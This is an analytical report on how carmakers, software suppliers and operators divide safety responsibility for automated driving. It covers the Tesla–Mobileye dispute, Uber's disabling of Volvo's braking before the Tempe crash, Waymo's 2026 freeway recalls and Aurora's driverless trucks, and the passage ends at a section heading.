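In July 2016, Mobileye announced that it would not work with Tesla beyond the EyeQ3. Seven months earlier, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had insisted that Tesla would keep using Mobileye's technology, according to *Mobileye Is Ending Its Relationship With Tesla on Future Self-Driving Car Tech* (Korosec, 2016).

Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, said in September that the company had left because Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". He objected to Tesla boasting about Autopilot while telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, according to Fortune's *Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together* (2016).

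Mobileye then said it had been warning Tesla since May 2015, before Autopilot's release. In a statement reprinted by Electrek (2016), it said Tesla should not allow hands-free use without substantial technological restrictions. Fortune (2016) reported that Mobileye also claimed Musk had promised Shashua in person that drivers would have to keep their hands on the wheel.

Tesla gave a commercial explanation for the split, according to Fortune's *Tesla Responds in Spat With Former Partner Mobileye* (2016). It said Mobileye had learned that Tesla was developing its own vision system and had tried to make Tesla stop, pay more and use Mobileye's products in future cars. Tesla said that when it refused, Mobileye withdrew and blamed safety. Musk had earlier given a milder reason, saying that Mobileye slowed Tesla down because it had to support hundreds of other car models, according to IBTimes UK's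 *Mobileye split from Tesla because Autopilot is 'pushing the safety envelope'*.

Both accounts could be true, since Mobileye may have worried about safety and also about losing a customer to an in-house rival. Mobileye called Tesla's allegations incorrect, but Electrek noted that Mobileye's statement did not try to refute some of the most serious ones. The data from Brown's car support Mobileye's complaint that Autopilot allowed long periods of hands-free driving.

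However, Mobileye complained publicly only after a death, although it probably knew much earlier how Tesla was using its product. In November 2015, the month after Autopilot's release, Mobileye apparently told investors on a call that Tesla was unusually willing to push its system fast and to its limits. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from a forum member's notes of the call, which CleanTechnica's *Tesla Implementing Mobileye’s Autopilot Quicker Than Anyone Else* (2015) relayed.

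### What Mobileye could do about it

Mobileye could warn Tesla in private, criticize it in public and decline to supply the next generation of technology. No public evidence shows that it could do more. The contract is not public and may have limited how Tesla could use the EyeQ3, but in the dispute Mobileye cited its talks with Musk rather than a breach of contract. The Drive reported that Shashua told analysts Mobileye did not want to supply technology while "not being in control of how it is being used".

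Even the threat to end supply was weak. Shashua said EyeQ3 shipments would continue "for the near future, and maybe for the longer future", according to Globes' *Mobileye to end cooperation with Tesla*. The split therefore affected only Tesla's later cars, and Autopilot stayed available in cars already on the road. Mobileye could afford to leave because it got only about 2% of its revenue from Tesla and had about 70% of the market for collision detection systems. A smaller supplier would probably have had even less influence.

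Mobileye was also poorly placed to investigate. The NTSB had to rely on Tesla to retrieve and interpret the car's data, and Tesla, unlike Mobileye, was a party to the investigation.

Mobileye's limits on use therefore reached the driver only as advice. Mobileye warned Tesla, Tesla warned drivers in a manual, and Brown either did not know about the warnings or did not follow them. Only Tesla could have built the limits into the car, since it controlled the map data, the steering-wheel sensor and the switch for Autopilot. But each limit would have made Autopilot, which Tesla sold as an expensive option, less useful. An assumption of use offers little protection if the only company able to enforce it has a reason not to.

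### What changed after the Florida crash

Tesla tightened the warnings in September 2016. Above 45 mph, the first warning came after two minutes without hands on the wheel, or three if the car was following another vehicle. A driver who triggered three warnings lost automatic steering for an hour or until the next restart. Musk said the changes would probably have prevented Brown's death. But the NTSB found that drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. It asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

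In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 under partial automation struck a truck crossing its path in Delray Beach, Florida, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. By then Tesla had replaced Mobileye's technology with its own. Mobileye had protected its reputation by leaving, but its departure had not made anyone enforce the limit.

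Regulators had more power to do so. A United Nations regulation for Europe, expected to apply from 2018, required lane-keeping systems to warn the driver after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and to switch off after a minute. In the United States, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, after NHTSA investigated further crashes and concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The recall added more alerts and checks through a software update.

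### Why Uber switched off Volvo's braking

In Arizona, Uber was both the software supplier and the fleet operator, and Volvo was the carmaker. Uber's self-driving unit fitted Volvo XC90s with its own sensors, computers and driving software. The cars came with City Safety, a Volvo driver assistance feature that warns of a collision and brakes automatically, including for pedestrians and cyclists. City Safety was active when a person drove the car but was disabled whenever Uber's driving system was on.

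The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives two reasons for switching off Volvo's City Safety system. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, so one system could easily misinterpret the other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent one. Volvo and Uber agreed that the systems were incompatible, and Volvo enabled Uber to set up the cars so that City Safety would switch off. Uber officials also said the car had been designed for a human driver, according to Streetsblog USA.

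This was a reasonable way to avoid a conflict between two systems, but Uber then needed an adequate replacement, and its own emergency braking was weaker. Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 meters per second squared each second. It then held back for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. The safety driver got no alert when that second began.

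If the car could still avoid the crash once that second had passed, it braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed. If it could not, it sounded an alert and slowed down gently. Uber had not designed the car to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and relied on the safety driver to do that.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

Just before 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019) was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The Uber car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The table compares the NTSB's timeline with what City Safety would have done, according to a simulation Volvo ran later.

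| Seconds before impact | Speed | Uber's driving system and safety driver | City Safety in Volvo's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 mph | The driver looks down | |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | The software classifies her as a bicycle that will stay in the next lane | Warns the driver |
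| 1.5 | 44 mph | The software detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Starts braking at 1.4 seconds |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The software predicts a bicycle in the car's path, and the one-second wait begins | |
| About 1 | | The driver looks up | |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The wait ends, an alert sounds and the software starts a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The driver turns the wheel | |

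The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. The driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

Uber's sensors had detected Herzberg early enough, but the software discarded her earlier positions every time it changed how it classified her, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily toward the car's lane. Uber had also not programmed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for such pedestrians, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

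Besides the one-second wait, Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up was a problem. Under that limit, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to go from nothing to the permitted maximum, but only 1.2 seconds remained when the software detected the emergency.

### Would City Safety have prevented the crash?

Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, assuming the driver did not react. City Safety avoided the collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the speed at impact to less than 10 mph.

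Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The Uber car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which City Safety was meant to handle pedestrians. But a British group, Thatcham Research, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle. A standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

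Uber had also given up City Safety's earlier warning. Uber's own alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. In the simulation, City Safety's warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, when the car was almost 50 meters from Herzberg. At full braking the car could have stopped in about 22 meters, so a driver who looked up and braked within a little over a second of that warning could have avoided her.

### The safety driver as a replacement

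The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she was looking down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and too little protection against complacency. Other contributing factors were that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona had not overseen testing sufficiently. Research consistently finds that people are poor at monitoring automation and miss more failures when failures are rare. A test car that usually drives well is therefore hard to supervise for hours.

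Uber had made the safety driver's job harder. Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events and could also watch the road. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, in less than a year they identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on phones.

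The NTSB found that Uber had deactivated City Safety without replacing its "full capabilities". Uber relied instead on a weaker automatic safeguard and a person, and did not adequately check whether that person was paying attention. Volvo knew that City Safety would be off. The two companies could have used an interface agreement to record what would replace City Safety and who had to show that the replacement was good enough.

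### The suppliers' statements and the criminal cases

Aptiv, which supplied the radar and camera for Volvo's system, told Bloomberg about a week after the crash that Uber had disabled the system. Aptiv said it did not want people to think its technology had failed. Mobileye, a supplier to Aptiv, ran its own software on the video of the crash and said that the software detected Herzberg about one second before impact, despite the poor picture. Neither statement showed what the complete Volvo system would have done, but both companies wanted to make clear that their products had not caused the crash.

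The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so it passed the question of the company's liability to the prosecutor of another Arizona county. In March 2019 that prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber and recommended further investigation of what the driver could have seen. In 2020 a grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

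The driver was the only person convicted, although the NTSB had found serious failings in how Uber designed and ran its tests. She had broken a clear rule. Each of Uber's decisions had removed some protection, but it is harder to show that any one of them was a crime.

### What Uber and the regulators changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. City Safety now stayed on. Solving the problems that had led the companies to switch it off had taken about nine months. Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command would take priority.

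Uber also removed the one-second wait and let the car brake hard to reduce the force of a crash. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and took into account that pedestrians might cross anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided hitting Herzberg. The company went back to having two people in each car, added a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and set up a safety department separate from the development teams. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora.

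Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. An order from earlier that month required companies to declare that their cars met certain conditions, but it applied only to cars with nobody inside, so Uber had not had to file anything. In October 2018 the governor set up a research institute for automated vehicles. Tempe removed a decorative brick path that had looked like a walkway leading to the place where Herzberg crossed, and put rocks there instead.

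The NTSB asked Arizona to require an application explaining how a company would manage the risk of crashes and inattentive drivers, and to have experts review it before granting a permit. By late 2019 the state had not done so. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to make companies' voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory and to evaluate them.

NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order made crash reports compulsory. But it does not require a company that switches off another company's safety feature to show, before testing on public roads, that it has an adequate replacement.

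## How do Waymo and its partners divide the work?

Waymo keeps nearly every safety task. It develops the driving system, owns the cars, holds the permits and helps cars that get stuck. Other companies build the base vehicles, look after them in depots and, in some cities, sell the rides. Waymo can therefore see and change the whole system, which avoids the kind of gap there was between Volvo and Uber in Tempe. But few outsiders can check Waymo's judgment, and in November 2026 a regulator overruled it on freeway driving.

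### Who does what

Carmakers supply Waymo with vehicles that don't have the driving system. Waymo and the contract manufacturer Magna then add the sensors and computers at a plant near Phoenix. Most of Waymo's cars are Jaguar I-PACE electric SUVs with the fifth generation of the driving system. A newer electric van, the Ojai, comes from Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, and uses the sixth generation. In October 2024, Hyundai agreed to build a third vehicle for Waymo, a version of its Ioniq 5, in Georgia.

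In California, Waymo holds both the permit to operate driverless cars and the permit to carry paying passengers. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the state commission that regulates passenger services, describes three teams on duty around the clock in case a trip goes wrong. A car that can't interpret a scene may contact remote assistance, whose staff reply with information and suggestions, such as a way around an obstruction. An event response team handles more serious disruptions and deals with police and firefighters. Roadside assistance goes to the car after events such as a collision, though Waymo may also call a towing company.

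Waymo has outsourced depot work more often than any other task. When Uber and Waymo announced their plans for Austin and Atlanta in September 2024, they said Uber would clean and repair the cars and run the depots. Waymo would remain responsible for testing and operating the driving system, roadside assistance and some passenger support. Waymo later chose Moove, a fleet company, to manage cars, depots and charging in Phoenix and Miami. It also announced similar arrangements with the car rental company Avis Budget in Dallas and with Lyft's subsidiary Flexdrive in Nashville.

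| Task | Waymo | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Base vehicle | Owns it | Jaguar and Zeekr; Hyundai under a 2024 agreement |
| Driving system | Develops, tests and updates it | |
| Fitting the driving system | Yes | Magna |
| Permits in California | Holds them | |
| Remote assistance and event response | Yes | |
| Roadside help | Yes | Towing companies when needed |
| Depot work | Varies by city | Uber in Austin and Atlanta; Moove, Avis Budget and Flexdrive elsewhere |
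| Sale of rides | Its own app in most cities | Uber's app in Austin and Atlanta |
| Recalls of the driving system | Decides on them, files them and makes the repair | |

The contracts behind these arrangements are not public. The companies have announced who does which task, but not what a depot company must report to Waymo, whether Uber may inspect safety records or who can stop the service if the partners disagree.

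Those terms matter because Waymo, like Nuro, depends on the depot for clean and undamaged sensors. Waymo may notice a problem in the data it receives from the cars, but the depot worker can look at the sensor up close.

### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

Waymo described its approach in papers from 2020 and 2025. It sorts safety evidence into three layers: the vehicle and its sensors, the way the software drives, and operations such as remote assistance. For driving behavior, it uses the same three kinds of test as Nuro. The 2025 paper lists twelve criteria for approving a software release, including predicted crash risk and compliance with traffic rules. People at Waymo weigh the results and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because no single score determines approval.

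According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, the company's Field Safety Committee reviews events on the road and can restrict the fleet at short notice. On May 19, 2026, it stopped driverless freeway trips because of events the day before. A Safety Board then considers whether the problem calls for a recall. After the May events, the board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall a week later.

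State permits set outer limits on the conditions in which Waymo may operate, but leave much of the judgment within those limits to the company. In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved operating conditions that included freeways, every speed limit, rain, fog and all hours. The main exclusion was widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo told the state that it validates its system before starting driverless service in a new area, and that it may narrow the conditions for some or all of its cars at any time.

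Waymo can enforce limits on where cars can drive far better than Mobileye could. If it decides to keep its cars off a flooded road or a freeway, it can build that limit into the software, and no customer can override it. But its interests are mixed, because it earns money from rides and every restriction reduces the number it can provide.

### What the mileage can show

Waymo's strongest public evidence of safety is its crash record. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). It also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

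How much 270 million miles can prove depends on how common the event is. The calculation that gave 300 million miles for a rate of one death per 100 million works for any distance, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. If fatal crashes happen independently of one another, then after *n* miles without one, the 95% upper bound on the rate per mile, *r*, is

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

For 270 million miles, the bound would be about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate for all driving in the United States. Even with no fatal crashes over that distance, Waymo could barely show that its cars have a lower rate than average. If every fatal crash counts, Waymo's cars have been in at least one. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. With one fatal crash, the 3 in the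 formula becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3.

A crash rate that includes such a crash measures how often somebody dies in a collision involving a Waymo. It is less useful for judging whether the software drove badly, because the empty car was standing still.

Injury crashes are common enough to support much firmer conclusions. If, for illustration, human drivers would have had four injury crashes per million miles, or 1,080 over the whole distance, a reduction of 82% would leave about 194. Chance could plausibly shift that count by around 14% either way, so the true reduction would be between about 79% and 85%. Serious crashes are rarer, so the estimate is less precise. If human drivers would have had 60 and Waymo's cars had 3, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%.

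These intervals account only for chance, not for other sources of error. Waymo chose the human benchmark, and someone has to estimate how many crashes people don't report. The cars also drove those miles with many versions of the software. A good average can hide a recent decline, or poor driving in one kind of situation, as Koopman and Widen warned.

Waymo's published crash comparison is also of limited use for judging the events of November 2026. In January 2026, Waymo described it as a comparison for surface streets, so it did not test the claim that the company's cars were safe on freeways. Crash counts leave out a car that passes a stopped school bus or drives among road workers without hitting anyone, so Waymo's crash record on city streets can be very good even though its cars keep making those mistakes.

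### How far old miles count for a new vehicle

Waymo redesigned the sensors when it moved its driving system from the Jaguar to the Ojai, which has a different body and brakes. The new system has 13 cameras, down from 29, and four lidar units, down from five. In August 2024, Waymo said that simulation and experience from earlier generations would let the new system start driving without a person at the wheel in about half the usual time.

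That is plausible for some kinds of evidence. Predicting whether a pedestrian will step off the curb depends little on the vehicle. But engineers can learn almost nothing about a heavier or lighter van from stopping distances measured in a Jaguar. Evidence about detecting a pedestrian at night falls in between, because the software may be similar but the cameras are different and in different places. To make a sensible argument for the Ojai, Waymo would therefore need to go through its safety claims one by one and decide which tests to repeat.

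Those decisions can greatly change the upper bound on the new vehicle's fatal crash rate. Suppose the old vehicle has driven 250 million miles and the new one 10 million, both without a fatal crash. If each old mile counts as a fraction *w* of a new one, the upper bound is 3/(10 million + *w* × 250 million) fatal crashes per mile.

| Value of an old mile, *w* | Upper bound on fatal crashes per 100 million miles |
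|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 8.6 |
| 0 | 30 |

The same driving record supports bounds that differ by a factor of 26, depending on *w*. Engineers set *w* by judging what the two vehicles have in common, since no measurement gives it directly. Anyone checking the safety claim would need to see the reasons for that judgment as well as the total mileage.

In its approval, California set the same operating conditions for both vehicles. Waymo told the state that its passenger safety procedures generally apply to both in the same way. Waymo may still have run new tests for the Ojai, but it does not explain in its public filing which earlier results it relied on.

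Shared software makes each new vehicle faster to introduce, but a mistake in it can affect the whole fleet. Waymo's freeway recall in June 2026 covered only the fifth-generation system, because the other vehicles needed a person at the wheel on freeways. Its November recalls covered both generations. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the freeway incidents that autumn also involved both.

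### Seven months of freeway failures

The freeway problems began in April 2026, when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. The table draws mainly on Waymo's recall reports and news accounts of them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Cars enter construction zones in Phoenix in six separate events |
| April 20 | The Field Safety Committee begins its review, and later restricts freeway driving until Waymo has improved how it handles closures |
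| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| May 19 | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| June 8 | The Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updates the software, and begins returning to freeways on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| November 6 | Waymo releases an update meant to keep cars away from closed lanes |
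| November 9 | Three cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
| November 10 | A car tries to pass police who are holding back freeway traffic |
| November 11 | The California DMV bars Waymo from freeways |
| November 17 | News of the ban appears, and Waymo confirms that it has paused freeway trips nationwide |
| November 19 | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles |

According to NHTSA, Waymo found two causes for the spring events. The software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The second cause can lead to harm without a malfunction, since a car might swerve away from a hazard, as its designers intended, and end up among road workers.

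The June update was meant to address both causes. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made the car slow down if it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that staff could identify planned closures and help a car that had entered one. The return to freeways was probably gradual, since *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) did not report it until July 29.

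The autumn incidents show that these measures were not enough. The measures may still have prevented some incursions, and freeway trips may have increased in the meantime, so we can't tell from the raw counts whether the cars had become better or worse. But after Waymo judged the cars ready to return to the freeway, they repeated the mistake that had led to their removal.

Waymo had even less time to find out whether the November 6 update worked. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four or five days. At that rate, two weeks would pass without an incident only about 5% of the time, so Waymo would have needed two quiet weeks to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen at all. Three days after the update, three cars entered a closed lane. Incidents like these also tend to come in groups, because several cars can meet the same closure on the same night, so a short quiet period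 is even less informative.

Waymo said that nobody reported a collision or injury in the closed-lane events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). This is weak reassurance because the autumn record covers only 11 events. With no collisions in 11 events, the exact version of the rule of three, which is used for small numbers, gives an upper bound of 24% on the chance that such an incursion ends in a crash.

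### Who acted in November, and who did not have to

The DMV acted because it considered the freeway trips an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). It restricted Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The ban will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

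California's order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where no order required it to. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas. The wider pause made sense because the cars in Arizona and Texas run the same kind of driving system, but passengers outside California depended on Waymo's own decision to stop.

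Waymo had completed the repair for one of the two recalls but not the other. The completed one concerned intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's signals but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the fleet on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. The other recall, NHTSA number 26E-086, concerned closed freeway lanes. Rivers reported on November 30 that it still had no software repair and that the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

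An operating limit can be a good temporary repair. Waymo had used the same approach in May 2026, after finding that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. By the time it submitted NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), every affected car had received an interim remedy. Such a limit is also much easier to verify than new driving software, because an outsider can see whether a Waymo is on the freeway but can't easily see whether its software can now recognize a closed lane.

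Neither recall required anything of Jaguar, Zeekr, Uber or the depot companies. In the June recall, Waymo listed itself as the manufacturer and its driving system as the defective equipment, and left the fields for component makers and purchasers blank. Because Waymo owned all the cars, it had no other owners or dealers to notify. It found the fault, wrote the repair and installed it on 3,871 vehicles in 13 days. By comparison, after the Tempe crash, Uber and Volvo took about nine months to make their two braking systems work together.

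Fast repairs help only if they work, and the freeway problem was not the only one to return. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall because its cars could stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. All the affected cars had the updated software by then, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that repair had failed. Claims Journal reported that the inquiry covers nearly 3,000 vehicles and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the repair.

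In both cases, the company that had made the mistake also decided that the mistake was fixed. Waymo probably had better data for that decision than anyone else, but it lacked somebody with access to the same data and no stake in getting the cars back into service. The DMV had no such stake, but it stepped in only after the failures had happened again on public roads.

### Uber as Waymo's partner and rival

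Of Waymo's partners, Uber has the most obvious reason to want its own view of Waymo's safety, because its name is on the app. The two companies announced their partnership in May 2023, five years after settling a trade secrets lawsuit. That October, Waymo (2023) said that Uber customers in Phoenix who ordered an ordinary ride could now be offered a driverless car, which they could accept or decline.

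Waymo's Phoenix arrangement with Uber ended in May 2026. Neither company announced this at the time, and passengers noticed first (Popa, 2026, *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years*). Uber said that the contract had reached its end date (Quartz, 2026) and called the program "an intentionally limited deployment" of just over a dozen vehicles (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Uber and Waymo End Robotaxi Deal in Phoenix*). Waymo moved the cars back into its own Phoenix fleet, and Uber said it would find another supplier of self-driving cars for the city.

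Neither company's statement suggests a disagreement about safety. Phoenix was the only city where passengers could order a Waymo through either Waymo's app or Uber's, so the companies competed for the same customers with the same cars. The partnership continued in Austin and Atlanta, where Uber's app offers hundreds of Waymos.

Their interests clash more openly in politics. *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app* (Popa, 2026) describes Uber's campaign in New Jersey and Washington, DC, to require a "hybrid network", in which any company that offers robotaxis must also offer human drivers on the same platform. One New Jersey draft would have required humans to handle 85% of rides for three years. In Washington, Uber opposed a bill that would allow robotaxis without a safety driver.

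Mixing robotaxis and human drivers is practical because the human drivers can still make the trip when a fault takes the robotaxis off the freeway. But a rule requiring this mix would also favor Uber, which already has the human drivers, over Waymo, which does not. Uber was also selling rides without safety drivers in Austin and Atlanta while it fought the Washington bill, so its position is poor evidence that it had found a safety problem in Waymo's cars.

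This rivalry makes it harder for either company to rely on what the other says about safety. Uber benefits if lawmakers become more cautious about robotaxis that operate without its platform. Waymo has reason to keep detailed driving data from Uber, which is promoting other self-driving car suppliers, including Nuro and Motional.

### What a partner can check without the driving data

A ride-hailing platform can learn a fair amount about a driving system without seeing inside it. Uber can draw on passengers' complaints, its depot workers' findings, public crash reports and recall notices. The freeway failures were also visible from outside the cars. Passersby could see a robotaxi among traffic cones, and a video of the Waymo that tried to pass the police spread widely online.

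A partner can use such information to spot problems, but not to establish that the cars are safe. Suppose it has sold 300,000 robotaxi trips averaging five miles, without a death. By the rule of three, those 1.5 million miles only show that the rate of fatal crashes is probably below 200 per 100 million miles, which is well over 100 times the national average. The partner would have to rely on Waymo's much larger record, and on Waymo's choice of benchmark and its judgment about which old miles still count.

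Checking a repair is even harder. To find out whether the June update had worked, an outsider would have wanted data on how often the cars approached closed lanes, how often they recognized them, how often remote staff had to step in, and how the new software behaved in simulations of the spring events. Only Waymo had all of this. A partner that heard of no incidents in July could not have told whether the cars had improved or had met few closures.

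Uber's one strong safeguard is that it can stop offering the cars. In Austin, its app tells passengers when a self-driving car is coming and lets them switch to a human driver, according to Fortune (2025). If its contract allows, Uber could presumably also make human drivers the default on routes where it has doubts about the cars. But without the driving data, it would have to choose between trusting Waymo and giving up the rides, much as Mobileye could only keep supplying Tesla or leave.

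A contract could give Uber better options without giving a rival all of Waymo's data. Waymo could promise to tell Uber within a day whenever the Field Safety Committee restricts the fleet, and to explain what evidence would justify lifting the restriction. An independent assessor could examine the driving logs and simulations under a duty of confidentiality, then tell both companies whether the evidence supports Waymo's conclusion. This would have helped in June only if the assessor had finished before the cars returned to the freeway and Uber had had the right to keep its passengers off freeways until then.

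## What changes when the carmaker has a say in whether the vehicle drives itself?

A carmaker that objects to driverless operation can get a human put back behind the wheel, but perhaps only while the software supplier needs its vehicles. In May 2025, the American truck maker PACCAR asked Aurora, which supplies self-driving software, to put a person in the driver's seat of its driverless PACCAR trucks. Aurora disagreed but complied. By July 2026, it was again running trucks with nobody in the front seats, using another manufacturer's vehicles. Volkswagen has more control over its self-driving van because it builds the van, seeks European approval for it and runs the tests in Los Angeles.

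### Aurora's launch and PACCAR's request

Aurora announced on May 1, 2025, that it had begun hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with two driverless trucks. Both trucks came from PACCAR, which owns the Peterbilt and Kenworth brands, according to Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025). Before the launch, Aurora had "closed" its safety case, meaning it considered every claim in the argument sufficiently supported.

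The companies may have disagreed even before the launch. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* reported that the Peterbilt logo was missing from the truck in Aurora's launch photos. On May 14, the short seller Bleecker Street Research claimed that Aurora did not yet have PACCAR's permission to use the trucks commercially without drivers. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so its claim is weak evidence by itself. But two days later, Aurora confirmed that PACCAR had asked for a change.

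Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025) that PACCAR wanted somebody behind the wheel because the base truck contained "certain prototype parts", which he did not name. Aurora considered the person unnecessary, citing 2.7 million tests that covered nearly 10,000 requirements, but it respected its long-time partner's request. PACCAR declined to comment.

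An Aurora employee, whom the company calls an observer, had already been riding in the back of the cab on some trips. If bad weather forced the truck to pull over, the observer could drive it the rest of the way. After PACCAR's request, the observer moved to the front.

Accounts differ on what the observer could do there. Insurance Journal reported that the observer would be able to intervene, but Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the truck and that the driving system would still do everything, including pulling over. Aurora told a trade magazine that PACCAR's request was not due to any safety or technical problem (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). That is hard to reconcile with Urmson's explanation, because whether a prototype part is ready for driverless use is a technical question.

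The observer also affects how to read Aurora's mileage. Aurora (2026) told investors that its system had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026 without a collision that Aurora attributed to the system. The trucks had covered only a little over 6,000 of those miles when PACCAR made its request, and an observer sat in the driver's seat for almost all the rest.

### What a driverless truck needs from the base vehicle

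If the power steering fails in an ordinary truck, the driver can still turn the wheel, though it takes a lot of strength. If the brake electronics fail, the pedal still sends compressed air to the brakes. A driving system can't use either backup, because it steers through a motor and brakes through electrically controlled valves. It therefore needs replacements for what a driver's arms and legs would do:

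- **Steering:** a second motor, or a second set of windings in the same motor, with its own controller.
- **Braking:** a second way to apply the brakes gradually. Heavy trucks already have springs that clamp the brakes on when air pressure drops too low, but these can leave the truck standing in a traffic lane.
- **Power:** two electrical supplies, separated so that a short circuit in one does not disable the other.
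- **Fault messages:** a fast and reliable signal from the truck to the driving system when any of these parts fails.

The backups have to keep working until the truck reaches a safe place. A truck slowing gently from 65 mph, at 2 meters per second squared, takes about 15 seconds and 210 meters to stop. If the road has no shoulder there, the truck has to keep driving on its backups until it reaches one.

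A backup that fails too often matters little for two trucks but a great deal for a large fleet. Suppose that the main steering motor fails once in 100,000 hours, an invented rate, and that the backup usually takes over. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that the company's trucks for one customer averaged more than 4,000 miles a week. At 60 mph, that is about 3,500 hours a year for each truck.

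| How often the backup fails when needed | Complete loss of steering with 2 trucks | With 200 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | Once in about 14,000 years | Once in about 140 years |
| 1 time in 20 | Once in about 290 years | Once in about 3 years |

The table assumes the two motors fail independently. If both rely on the same connector or contain parts from the same batch, a complete loss of steering could be much more common.

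### Was PACCAR right to object?

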